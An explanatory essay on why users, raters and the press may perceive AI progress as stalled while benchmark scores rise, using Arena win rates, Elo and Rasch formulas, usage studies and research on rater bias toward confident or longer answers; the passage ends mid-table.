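# Perceived AI plateaus: when users and raters cannot see further improvement

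## What a perceived plateau is and how AI models are judged

A perceived plateau is the impression among users, raters or the press that AI models have stopped improving. A rater is anyone, whether paid, volunteer or expert, who scores or compares model answers. The models are mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from very large amounts of text and which a few companies replace with newer versions every few months. The impression has sometimes taken hold while measured capability was rising. Measured capability is what a model achieves on tasks with a fixed scoring standard, such as a known answer, a passing test or the time a skilled human would need. One explanation is that the newer gains are on tasks most people never give the models, or in answers most people cannot check.

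The mismatch was unusually clear in December 2024. On the 19th, Bloomberg Businessweek's *AI Giants Seek New Tactics Now That ‘Low-Hanging Fruit’ Is Gone* (2024) described software at OpenAI and Google that had fallen short of the companies' expectations. A day later, the Wall Street Journal's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024) covered OpenAI's troubles with GPT-5. A New York Times report from the same week, republished by Malaysia's The Star as *Is tech industry already on cusp of artificial intelligence slowdown?* (2024), quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as saying, "Everyone in the industry is seeing diminishing returns."

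On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, a "reasoning" model, which spends extra computing time working through a problem before it answers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) reported that o3 scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred advanced mathematics problems, where the previous best was about 2%. According to OpenAI's charts, noted down by the programmer Simon Willison during the broadcast, o3 scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, compared with 78.0% for its predecessor, o1. Those figures came from OpenAI. The nonprofit behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, which are easy for people but hard for language models, ran its own test of o3 and published the results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The model solved 75.7% of the puzzles, or 87.5% with about 172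 times the computing power. GPT-4o, released earlier that year, had solved 5%.

These reports contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. Much of the slowdown reporting was about the method companies had used for several years, improving their models by training them on more text. Hassabis and others now said that the text was running out. This is consistent with ARC Prize's view that nobody could have reached o3's scores by putting more computing power behind GPT-4. Models could keep improving through a different method even as gains from the first one shrank. The Times report described that second method, in which models learn from their own trial and error, and noted that it worked only in fields such as mathematics and programming, where an answer is plainly right or wrong. Most newspaper readers would rarely see gains of that kind.

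### Lovely's essay and Cowen's division

The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible* (TIME, 8 January 2025) that AI was still progressing, but in ways most people couldn't see. On the hardest graduate-level science questions, the best model scored barely above chance in June 2023, and by September 2024 o1 had passed the human experts. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source software, the top score rose from 4.4% to about 72% in a year. Lovely also cited an experiment by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, which gave engineers and AI agents (models that act over many steps with tools) the same machine-learning problems. The agents did better with two hours to work, and the median engineer did better over longer periods, though at eight hours the best agents still beat more than a third of the engineers.

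Lovely argued that the vast majority of people would miss such gains because they do not do graduate-level science. Meanwhile, they could still easily see chatbots make mistakes, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry", which sceptics shared. Lovely acknowledged that the past year's hidden gains might not add up to a leap like the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and that there might never be another leap that large. The argument is therefore compatible with the view that progress has become less dramatic. TIME later removed a reference to a retracted paper from the essay.

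Lovely had held the opposite view himself. In his newsletter the next day, Obsolete's *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*, he quoted his June 2024 judgement that the year since GPT-4 had brought only "marginal improvements", and said he now thought it wrong. He put his change of mind down mainly to the reasoning models, and OpenAI did not show its first until September 2024. His June judgement may therefore have been roughly fair when he made it and a poor guide to the following six months, rather than a failure to see progress that had already happened.

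The economist Tyler Cowen reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in September 2025, the month after OpenAI released GPT-5. In *How to think about AI progress*, published on Marginal Revolution, he applied an idea from Austrian capital theory, that people finish easy, short-term projects before hard, long-term ones. He wrote that the best models already give near-perfect answers to a wide range of queries, such as how many r's are in "strawberry", and that those answers will not get much better. Answers to some other questions, such as the meaning of life, are limited because nobody has specified the questions well enough for an ideal answer to exist. Cowen saw steady and impressive progress on hard concrete problems, for example in the biosciences, but thought it would take years to affect daily life. Clinical trials and drug approval are slow however good the model is. He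 therefore expected people to complain that AI progress was failing them, and thought they would be mostly wrong.

If Cowen is right, someone who says "the models have stopped improving" is mistaken, but someone who says "newer models have not made my life any better" is correct, and may stay correct for a decade. Cowen's post sorts uses into kinds but offers no measurements, so the sorting still has to be tested against data.

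Neither writer says much about the other half of the explanation, which is that people cannot check some answers. The newsletter Strange Loop Canon came closer when it discussed whether AI had hit a wall. It attributed that feeling partly to tests that the models had already saturated and partly to people's limited ability to evaluate the models, with o1's better legal reasoning as an example. A layperson who reads two legal analyses may well find both convincing.

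### Four things that "plateau" can refer to

People say "plateau" when users' impressions, raters' scores, press reception or measured capability stop improving, and each of these can change without the others.

Users share their impressions through surveys, posts and complaints. These impressions reflect real use, but users know which model is answering, choose their own requests, and compare the results with what they remember or hoped for. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) defines a complaint as a comparison between what a person receives and what the person expected, either of which can change. High expectations alone can therefore produce disappointment. In an earlier TIME story on the supposed slowdown, Jaime Sevilla, director of the research group Epoch AI, recalled talking to people at OpenAI and Anthropic who had expected AI to be writing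 PhD theses by then. He thought the actual state of things might feel "anti-climactic" to them.

Press reception includes both what outlets print and what they leave out. Lovely complained that many mainstream news sites did not mention o3 in the weeks after its announcement, though he granted in his newsletter that the slowdown stories contained important reporting. Such stories draw on executives, budgets and release schedules. They can describe a company's difficulties accurately and still be a poor measure of what its next model can do, and they don't record what users think.

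Measured capability comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In the simplest benchmarks, the scorer compares the model's answer with a known one. SWE-bench instead uses programming repairs, which are self-checking because the scorer can verify the result automatically. These scores don't depend on anyone's taste, and the same test can rank a model from 2023 and one from 2026. But Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) warn in *Chatbot Arena* that models may have seen the questions in training. Many of the things people want from a chatbot also have no single right answer to score against. And scores flatten once models solve nearly all of a benchmark, whether or not the models are still improving.

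The o3 score doesn't show how the model was trained or what it cost to run. OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the public training puzzles for ARC-AGI, and ARC Prize could not say how much of the score came from that. The cheaper configuration cost about $26 a puzzle by ARC Prize's later estimate, compared with roughly $5 for a person. None of this makes the jump from 5% to 75.7% unreal, but a benchmark score describes a particular system with a particular budget, and customers may get a different system.

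### Blind comparisons, win rates and the Elo formula

Raters' scores fall between impressions and benchmarks. The best-known source is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a free public website that university researchers started in 2023. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". Arena reveals the names only after the vote, so the comparison is blind and the visitor cannot reward a model for its reputation.

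Chiang and colleagues explain why the site does not ask for marks out of ten. With so many voters, they could not set one grading scale that everyone would apply in the same way. Choosing the better of two answers requires no scale. That choice is a relative verdict. The "both are bad" button records an absolute verdict, a judgement that an answer is or is not good enough, and Chen and colleagues put the difference between the two in a small model. Let q_a and q_b be the quality of the two answers as the voter perceives it, and r the threshold an answer must reach before the voter accepts it. Then:

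- the voter presses "both are bad" when the larger of q_a and q_b is below r;
- otherwise, when the vote is decisive, A wins if q_a is greater than q_b.

Suppose a voter privately scores two answers 6 and 7. If the voter's threshold for an acceptable answer is 5, the second answer wins. If the threshold is 8, the same voter rejects both, so absolute verdicts can worsen even when the models have not changed. Now suppose instead that both models improve and their answers score 8 and 9. The second still wins by the same margin, so a relative verdict between them does not show that both improved. Relative verdicts can register that progress only if new models are compared with old ones.

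The q's are perceived qualities. If one answer is sound and the other contains an error that the voter cannot detect, the two may look equal, and each will then be about equally likely to win the vote.

The simplest summary of many relative verdicts is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which raters prefer one model's answer to another's. With hundreds of models there are too many pairs to list, so leaderboards turn the wins and losses into one number per model. Arena began with the Elo rating, a system from chess. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, write it out for language models. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A, which is its predicted win rate when there are no ties, is

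E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Models with equal ratings each have an expected win rate of 50%. A lead of 400 points gives ten-to-one odds, or a win rate of about 91%. The rating gap is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the odds of winning. For example, a model that wins 60% of its comparisons with another has odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. The logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.176, so the model is rated about 70 points higher.

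After each comparison, the system adjusts the rating according to how far the result differed from the prediction. The new R_A is R_A + K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. With K at 32, a win over an equal adds 16 points, and a win over a model 400 points weaker adds only about 3. One drawback is that the order of the comparisons affects the final ratings. Boubdir and colleagues found that the ratings were unstable when two models were nearly equal, and sometimes didn't match the true order. Arena has since moved to a related method, the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same S-shaped curve but fits all the votes together. In both systems, only the differences between ratings matter, so adding 100 points to every model would not change any prediction.

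The highest-ranked models have similar ratings. On its "everyday chat" leaderboard of 22 November 2026, built on 9.2 million votes, Arena (2026) rated the first model 1,527 and the tenth 1,501. By the Elo formula, those 26 points correspond to a win rate of about 54%. A single user who compared the two models blind, with no ties, would need about 700 comparisons to distinguish a 54% preference from chance at the usual 95% level, and about 100 for a 60% preference. Few people run such a trial. One person's experience is a small sample, even when the better model is better at the things that person asks for.

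### The argument in premises

Stated exactly, the explanation that Lovely and Cowen gave in prose runs as follows.

1. Measured capability rose over the period in question.
2. The gain lies in tasks the observer does not set, or in answers the observer cannot check.
3. The observer's impression is therefore weak evidence about those tasks.
4. So felt stagnation does not show a stall.

The second premise covers two situations. In the first, called a task ceiling, the answers to the observer's requests are already so good that a better model cannot visibly improve on them, so any further gains must appear on other tasks. In the second, called a judge ceiling, the observer sets hard tasks but lacks the expertise to tell a better answer from a worse one.

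The step from the second premise to the third is a point about evidence. A feeling of stagnation is evidence of a stall only to the extent that it is more likely in a stall than under continued progress. In an invented example, someone starts out thinking a stall and continued progress equally likely, and believes that 90% of users would feel stagnation in a real stall. If only 30% would feel it under progress that reached their own tasks, then meeting a user who feels it should raise the probability of a stall from 50% to 75%. If 80% would feel it under progress that missed their tasks, the probability should rise only to about 53%, because the user would probably have felt it even without a stall.

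The third premise applies only to tasks outside the observer's view, a limit that enthusiasts tend to overlook. The impression of a plateau is weak evidence about those tasks, but it may be very good evidence about the tasks the observer does see. A translator who finds that three successive models handle her contracts equally well has learned something true about contracts, and no FrontierMath score refutes it. The second premise also needs separate evidence that the user's requests were at a ceiling. Without that evidence, anyone can answer any disappointment by saying that the improvement must be somewhere the user did not look, and no complaint could count against the claim of progress.

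The o3 episode supports the first premise better than the second. In December 2024 OpenAI let only a limited number of safety and security researchers use o3. Ordinary users failed to notice it because they did not have it, so a ceiling on what they can perceive isn't needed to explain the failure. They did not get the same system later, either. When OpenAI released a model called o3 in April 2025, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported OpenAI's confirmation that it differed from the December version. The April model scored 41% and 53% on the same puzzles at its low and medium settings, far above GPT-4o's 5% but well below the figure in the announcement. GPT-5 is a fairer test because the public could use it from the first day.

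Even if we grant all its premises, the argument shows only that the impression of a plateau is uninformative. Its first premise assumes that progress continued, and that premise depends entirely on the benchmarks. Someone who thinks the models had practised on the puzzles, or that the scores do not carry over to ordinary work, can agree that the impression proves nothing and still believe that progress stalled.

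## When everyday requests are already answered well

Test theory, the statistics behind exam scoring, has a formula that makes Cowen's claim about near-perfect answers easier to examine. Statisticians call it the Rasch model. It gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, both on one scale, and sets the chance of a correct answer at

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

When ability and difficulty are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The curve has the same S-shape as the Elo formula, with the question in place of the opponent.

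Suppose a new release raises an AI model's ability from 3 to 5. Its success rate rises from 98.2% to 99.8% on an easy request with a difficulty of −1, and from 27% to 73% on a hard one with a difficulty of 4. The odds of success grow about sevenfold in both cases, but users notice failures rather than odds. Someone who sends the easy request once a day would see the old model fail about every eight weeks on average, and the new one less than once a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level, that person would need roughly 650 attempts with each model for the easy request and about 15 for the hard one.

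Performance on the easy request has reached the task ceiling, and a blind comparison cannot reveal much improvement there either. If a voter picks the correct answer when only one is correct, and otherwise chooses at random, the newer model's win rate is 50% plus half the difference between the two models' success rates. This is 50.8% on the easy request, or about 5 Elo points, and 73% on the hard one, or about 174 points.

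The formula assumes that answers are either right or wrong and that a single number can describe a model's ability. Neither assumption is quite true of chatbots, which can answer hard questions correctly and fail easy ones. The formula shows what a ceiling would look like, but it doesn't show whether people's real requests are as easy as the one in the example.

### How easy requests dilute a comparison

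Leaderboards average over many requests, so the easy ones shrink the measured gap between models. Imagine that a newer model wins 90% of votes on the hardest 10% of prompts, and that the votes on all other prompts are coin flips. Its overall win rate is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 50%, or 54%. On the hard prompts alone it leads by 382 Elo points, and on the full mix by about 28. The lead depends heavily on the share of hard prompts:

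| Share of hard prompts | Overall win rate | Elo lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 382 |
| 50% | 70% | 147 |
| 10% | 54% | 28 |
| 1% | 50.4% | 3 |

One person trying a few prompts would see almost no sign of the improvement. If five prompts are drawn from the 10% mix, there is a 59% chance that none of them is hard. The newer model wins the majority in about 57% of these five-prompt tests, compared with 50% for either of two identical models. So more than four in ten testers would prefer the older model. A tester who got one hard prompt would have one informative verdict and four random ones, and could not tell which was the informative one.

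An overall win rate of 54% could come from a big lead on a small share of hard prompts, or from a slight preference for the newer model on every prompt, perhaps because it is friendlier. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what people ask and whether the gap widens as prompts get harder.

### What people ask, and what Altman said about it

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by people who worked at OpenAI, is the largest study of chatbot use. It sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and mid-2025, and used a language model to classify the messages so that no person read them. Nearly 80% of use was for practical guidance, information or writing. In about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, for instance by editing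 or translating it. About 10% of all messages were requests for tutoring or teaching, and only 4.2% concerned programming. In June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work.

This mix appears to fit the task-ceiling explanation, because recent gains have been largest in programming and mathematics. In a hypothetical case, a release wins 90% of programming comparisons and ties on everything else. If 4.2% of messages are about programming, its overall win rate is 51.7%, a lead of 12 Elo points. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their figure with an earlier analysis of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, where programming made up 33% of work-related conversations. With that mix, the same release would win 63% of comparisons and lead by 94 points. Two groups of users could therefore disagree about whether AI had stalled, even though both described their own experience correctly.

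The classifiers recorded what messages were about, whether they were for work and what kind of help the user wanted, but not how hard the requests were. "Practical guidance" covers a workout plan, but it could also cover a question about a complicated lease that a lawyer would find difficult. The sample also leaves out business and education accounts, where demanding requests may be more common, and it ends before the models of late 2025 and 2026.

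In August 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the models have already saturated the chat use case" and that "They're not gonna get much better", as quoted in Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025). He added that the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, "has passed". According to the technology newsletter Platformer, he was speaking on the record at a San Francisco dinner with ten reporters, a week after the launch of GPT-5 had set off a backlash. TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Is Already Talking About GPT-6* reported that he had acknowledged that chatbot capability may have plateaued.

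But Altman introduced the remark by saying that the models were still improving rapidly, and he rejected the view that progress was hitting a wall. He also told the reporters that scientists said they could finally do real research with GPT-5. Like Cowen, he was distinguishing ordinary conversation from harder work. He was also explaining away a badly received product, and Axios reported no measurement to support his remark. In OpenAI's own preference tests earlier that year, testers had favoured GPT-4.5 over an older model even on everyday queries.

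Later votes give some reason to doubt that chat was already saturated. In October 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shared first place on Arena's general text leaderboard. By 22 November 2026 it had fallen to 95th, behind many newer models. Voters would have had little reason to prefer so many later models if they could not see any improvement in the answers. Altman's claim could still be true if the newer models won only on the harder prompts that Arena's visitors submit, or if voters liked their style more than their substance.

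### Whether the gaps widen on harder prompts

Scores on Arena's general leaderboard are also close below the top ten. In November 2026, the first model was 34 points ahead of the fifteenth, which corresponds to a win rate of about 55%. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, was only 4 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.6%.

If easy prompts cause this crowding, the gaps should widen on harder prompts. The clearest evidence comes from one week in October 2025. On the general text board, the *Leaderboard Overview* from LMArena (now Arena) rated Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1,451 and the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 at 1,446, and ranked them equal. On the board for hard prompts, the Claude model led by 22 points, with 1,484 (±7) to Gemini's 1,462 (±6).

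They also put the models in the opposite order, which dilution alone cannot do. Adding random votes to the hard-prompt votes would shrink Claude's lead but not reverse it. If the small deficit was real, voters must have preferred Gemini's answers on some of the other prompts. When two models have different strengths, a general board can show them as equal because their advantages cancel. In another example, Claude Fable 5.2 led the creative writing category in November 2026 while ranking eighth on the general board, according to Arena.

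Some models still scored almost the same on hard prompts. On the same October 2025 board, GPT-5 at its high setting scored 1,449, while the older, non-reasoning GPT-4o (March 2025 version) scored 1,448. Either voters saw little difference between them even on difficult requests, or their advantages again cancelled out.

Arena's category for software and IT is harder still for the dilution account to explain. One would expect technical prompts to spread the models out, but in November 2026 the ratings there were closer together than on the general board:

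| Model | Points behind the leader, general board | Points behind the leader, software and IT |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 46 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91 | 78 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 222 | 197 |
| The 15th-placed model | 34 | 22 |

Several things could produce this pattern. Many of the software questions may be easy, since fixing a missing bracket counts as technical just as redesigning a database does. Voters may be unable to judge the code they are shown. The models may also be about equally good at the programming tasks people bring to a chat window.

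These comparisons should be treated with caution because Arena fits each board to a different set of votes. A 22-point gap on one board predicts a win rate of about 53% among that board's voters, on that board's prompts. The same gap on another board measures something different, so subtracting one gap from another does not give the effect of difficulty. Arena's visitors also differ from ChatGPT's. Arena's software and IT category holds about a third of the votes on the general board, while 4.2% of ChatGPT messages are about programming. The categories are not identical, but the difference is large enough to suggest that ordinary users send fewer technical requests than Arena's voters do.

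The scores on Arena's general leaderboard also limit how many of its prompts can be at a ceiling, where voters see no difference between a weaker model and a stronger one. Granite 4.1 8B, a small IBM model, trails the leader by 222 points, which means the leader wins about 78% of their decisive comparisons. Voters therefore saw no difference on at most 44% of prompts, even assuming they chose the leader whenever they saw a difference and guessed otherwise. So more than half of the prompts are hard enough, or depend enough on taste, for voters to distinguish a small model from the best one. By the same reasoning, voters may have seen no difference between the first and fifteenth models on as many as 90% of prompts.

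In November 2025 Arena added an "Expert" category of difficult professional prompts, which it recommends as "a great way to differentiate between frontier models". According to the guide site Local AI Master, the category covers the hardest 5.5% of prompts, and the hard-prompts board covers the hardest third. A related test, Arena-Hard, consists of 500 difficult prompts from real users. According to LLM Stats' *Arena Hard*, it separates models three times as much as MT-Bench, an older set of chat questions. However, language models judge the answers in Arena-Hard, so this does not show that people would see the larger gaps.

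### Measuring whether a prompt can tell two models apart

Rather than guess which prompts are hard, Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, measured how far two models' answers to a given prompt differ. They call the measure separability. A language model gives somewhat different answers each time it runs, so they collected five answers from each model and used software to score the similarity of every pair. Let S_AA be the average similarity among model A's own answers, S_BB the same for model B, and S_AB the average similarity between A's answers and B's. The separability of the prompt is

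δ = max(S_AA, S_BB) − S_AB.

For example, if the average similarity is 0.9 among A's own answers but 0.4 between A's answers and B's, and B's answers vary more than A's, then δ is 0.5 and the models are easy to tell apart. If the similarity between the models were 0.85, δ would be 0.05, and a comparison would depend mostly on which of each model's possible answers the rater happened to see.

To test this, Ghosh and colleagues hired 30 raters, who read news articles or dialogues and compared five pairs of summaries for each. On 100 news articles, raters consistently chose the same model only 46% of the time. Where separability was 0.2 or lower, most sets of ratings were inconsistent, meaning that a rater favoured different models in different pairs. Consistency improved as separability rose. A user who asks two chatbots to summarise an article and prefers one summary may well prefer the other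 chatbot's after running the same request again.

The same collection of news articles had been more useful for comparing earlier programs built specifically for summarising. The models were also easier to tell apart when translating from Czech than from German, which has far more text to learn from. Both results fit the idea that a task no longer distinguishes models once they all do it well, although models can also give similar answers because they share the same weakness.

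Another result fits poorly with the dilution account. Ghosh and colleagues recalculated Elo ratings so that votes on highly separable prompts counted for more. With their settings, a vote on a prompt with a separability of 0.7 moved the ratings about 1.7 times as far as usual, and one at 0.2 less than half as far. The gaps between models narrowed, when they should have widened if easy prompts had been hiding a large difference. Ghosh and colleagues call the result a pilot, and with so few votes, the smaller steps on low-separability prompts may have kept the ratings close together. Still, the result shows that giving uninformative prompts less weight need not uncover a hidden lead.

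Separability has two other limits as evidence about ceilings. It measures how much answers differ, not how good they are, so two equally good answers of very different lengths can score high. The models that Ghosh and colleagues compared, such as GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-7B, are also several generations old, and the differences between today's models on news summaries may be larger or smaller.

### Everyday requests that still fail

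Regular users can object that chatbots still get ordinary things wrong, such as inventing a reference or an opening time, or rewriting a whole letter when the user wanted one sentence fixed. If such failures are common, a better model could handle these requests much better, and users would be able to see the difference.

User satisfaction varies enough by topic to give the objection some weight. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), which summarises the OpenAI study, reports seven good ratings for every bad one in conversations about self-expression, but only about two to one for technical help and for multimedia. Requests for advice or information also got better ratings than requests to carry out a task. About a third of the ratings for technical help were bad, which is hard to reconcile with saturation.

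The Rasch formula shows roughly how much room that leaves. If we treat a bad rating as a failure, a two-to-one ratio of good to bad ratings puts the model's ability only about 0.7 above the difficulty of the request. The two-unit improvement from the earlier example would cut bad ratings from one in three to about one in sixteen, which users could hardly miss. On self-expression, it would cut them from one in eight to about one in fifty. Ratings are only a rough stand-in for success, because a bad rating can reflect high expectations as well as a poor answer, and a user who does not notice an invented fact may rate the answer as good.

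The kind of request affects which failures are likely. Someone who pastes in a paragraph for editing has already supplied the facts, so misread intent is the bigger danger, whereas someone who asks about a product or a current event depends on the model for the facts. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* notes that information-seeking grew from 14% to 24% of ChatGPT conversations while writing fell from 36% to 24%. A large part of everyday use was therefore moving towards requests on which the model can easily make a confident error without the user noticing.

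Some failures would remain even with a perfect model. If a request is so vague that half the people who send it want a short answer and half want a long one, any model that answers immediately will disappoint many of them, so success on such requests levels off well below 100%. Users may then be right that newer models are no better and that the answers are still not good enough. This limit on improvement differs from a task ceiling, where the answers are already good.

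A win rate near 50% is not sufficient evidence that a type of request is saturated, because two models will split the votes evenly whether both answer perfectly or both invent a court case. Arena's "both are bad" button can help distinguish these cases if voters notice the errors. To claim that email drafting, for example, has reached its ceiling, a researcher needs to show both that new models rarely beat old ones and that people rarely reject both drafts.

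### Whether users start asking for more

The analysis so far holds the mix of requests fixed. But if people learn that a new model can do more, they may ask for more, and the improvement would then become visible after a delay. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, tested a version of this idea with text-to-image generators.

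The 1,893 participants each had to reproduce a target image as closely as they could. They had up to 25 minutes and had to make at least 10 attempts. The best fifth earned a bonus worth twice the basic payment. The experimenters randomly assigned each person to OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its more capable successor DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 silently rewrote the prompts, and did not tell participants which one they had. Software scored how closely each picture matched the target.

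People with DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than people with DALL-E 2, and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. To separate the two effects, Jahani and colleagues reran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3. The better model accounted for 51% of the total improvement, and the changes in people's prompts accounted for the rest. The researchers also ran the DALL-E 3 users' more detailed prompts on DALL-E 2 and found no significant benefit, so the extra detail helped only with the better model.

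In this experiment, anyone who tested the new release by resending old requests would have missed about half of the gain. The whole gain was only about 0.19 standard deviations, so even someone who had tried both generators might not have noticed it. GPT-4's automatic rewriting of requests removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage, often because it added details or changed what the person meant.

Participants in the experiment learned to describe the same task in more detail, which doesn't show that people set harder tasks for better models. Every participant had a fixed target, a cash incentive and a picture to compare with the target after each attempt. An office worker who uses a chatbot to polish emails has no comparable signal that a new version could also check the figures in a spreadsheet, and may never ask it to.

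People can also adapt in the opposite direction. *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023) studied how people reworded prompts to Midjourney, another image generator. Over a session, prompts came to include more "magic words", which add little content, and became more predictable to a language model. One explanation the study considers is that users were learning to write in a way the generator handled easily. Users who learn to avoid what fails make easier requests, and they may keep doing so after a better model could handle harder ones.

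The ChatGPT figures show little sign of a general move towards harder work, at least up to mid-2025. Between June 2024 and June 2025, work-related messages more than tripled, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the falling share of work messages mainly to changing habits among existing users rather than to new ones. This shift took place while OpenAI was releasing its first reasoning models. Some of the non-work questions were no doubt demanding, but the growth was not concentrated in the kinds of work where benchmarks showed the largest gains.

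## When an answer is beyond the judge's expertise

Even a user who sets hard tasks can miss an improvement. Suppose a tenant asks two chatbots whether her landlord can enforce a clause in the lease. One answer relies on the current statute and the other on a repealed version, but both read like the work of a competent solicitor. The tenant has reached a judge ceiling because she does not know enough law to tell which answer is better.

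When a legal question is beyond a tenant's expertise, following the worse of two answers may cost her money, whereas at a task ceiling she could safely follow either. Votes can split close to 50% in both cases. Researchers can tell the cases apart by showing the same answers, without the models' names, to specialists such as property lawyers. If the lawyers consistently prefer one model, the tenants split evenly because they lacked the expertise to judge the answers. If the lawyers also split evenly and find both answers acceptable, the request is probably at a task ceiling.

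The earlier example of dilution, in which a newer model won 90% of votes on the hardest 10% of prompts, assumed that every voter could judge the answers. If half the voters recognise the better answer 90% of the time and the other half guess, the newer model's win rate on those prompts falls to 70%. If votes on all other prompts split evenly, its overall win rate is 52%, a lead of about 14 Elo points. This is half the lead it would have if every voter could judge the answers.

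More generally, let h be the share of hard prompts, s the share of voters who can judge them, and p the rate at which those voters choose the better answer. If everyone else guesses, then

overall win rate = 50% + h × s × (p − 50%).

Because the formula multiplies h by s, halving the share of competent voters has the same effect as halving the share of hard prompts. Readers can't tell from the overall rating which of the two is keeping a model's lead small.

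Random guesses by voters who can't judge an answer shrink the better model's lead, but a bias that many of them share can reverse it. Suppose that on hard prompts, competent voters choose the better answer 90% of the time, while the others choose the worse answer 60% of the time because it sounds more confident. If half of all voters are competent, the better model still wins 65% of comparisons. If one in five is competent, it wins 50%, and if one in ten is, it wins 45% and ranks below the worse model.

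### How users find out whether an answer was good

Economists call goods whose quality the buyer cannot judge "credence goods", a term from Michael Darby and Edi Karni's 1973 paper *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. One of their examples was the removal of an appendix. The patient feels the same after the operation whether or not the appendix was diseased, and so never learns from experience whether the surgeon's advice was right. Darby and Karni contrasted credence goods with goods that buyers can inspect before paying and goods that buyers learn about through use.

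Chatbot answers divide in a similar way:

| When the user finds out | Example | How a better model shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| At once | A spreadsheet formula, or code that has to run | Fewer visible failures |
| Later | A revision plan, or advice on a negotiation | Better outcomes, mixed with luck |
| Never | A legal opinion that no court tests, or a summary of a report the user does not read | Hardly at all |

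Delayed results are weaker evidence than they seem. If one model's advice works out 70% of the time and another's 80%, a user would need roughly 290 decisions with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95% confidence level. She also never learns what would have happened if she had followed the other model's advice.

One answer can belong to more than one row. A user may see at once that a program runs correctly but never discover its security hole. An answer's row also depends on who is asking. A Finnish translation of a contract is a credence good to someone who reads no Finnish, but a bilingual lawyer could check it in an afternoon.

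This sorting limits how much the judge ceiling can explain. Many of the largest measured gains have been on self-checking tasks in programming and mathematics, where nobody has to judge the answer by eye. The ceiling hides any gains on answers like the legal opinion, and any gains on self-checking answers that people judge without running the check. Arena's voters may judge code this way, which would help explain why the ratings on its software prompts are so close.

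### What raters go by instead

A rater who cannot judge the substance of an answer still has to vote, and the easiest things to see are its confidence, length, layout and manner. In 2023, researchers measured how these features influence votes, using models now several generations old. The error rates they found don't carry over to current models, but the experiments show how a rater can go wrong.

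In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested how a confident tone affects people's judgments of AI answers. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and unsure. One group of crowd workers scored the answers from 1 to 5, and another marked whether they contained particular errors. Hosking and colleagues then checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

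The crowd workers missed factual errors, and missed more of them when the answer was assertive. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer in the cautious answers, which tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be perfect. That correlation alone does not prove bias, because better answers may also sound more assertive.

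Rater carelessness does not explain the result. In an earlier round with 900 answers, Hosking and colleagues included some that responded to a different question, and raters scored these lower than the answer beside them more than 97% of the time. In the same round, refusals lowered scores far more than factual errors did. The study's main weakness is that the people who estimated the true error rates had also designed the experiment.

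Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, planted the errors themselves. They took 40 general questions and had GPT-4 answer each in twelve ways, varying the length, the grammar and the number of factual errors. In the version with major errors, the advice on stress included ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a blend of flute-playing and yoga. A crowd of 377 American workers judged 5,280 pairs of answers, and 20 people with master's degrees judged a sample of 200. The answers received these Elo ratings:

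| Answer | Crowd workers | Raters with master's degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1,032 | 1,024 |
| About three major factual errors | 1,025 | 892 |
| Correct facts, faulty grammar | 1,015 | 1,108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1,029 |

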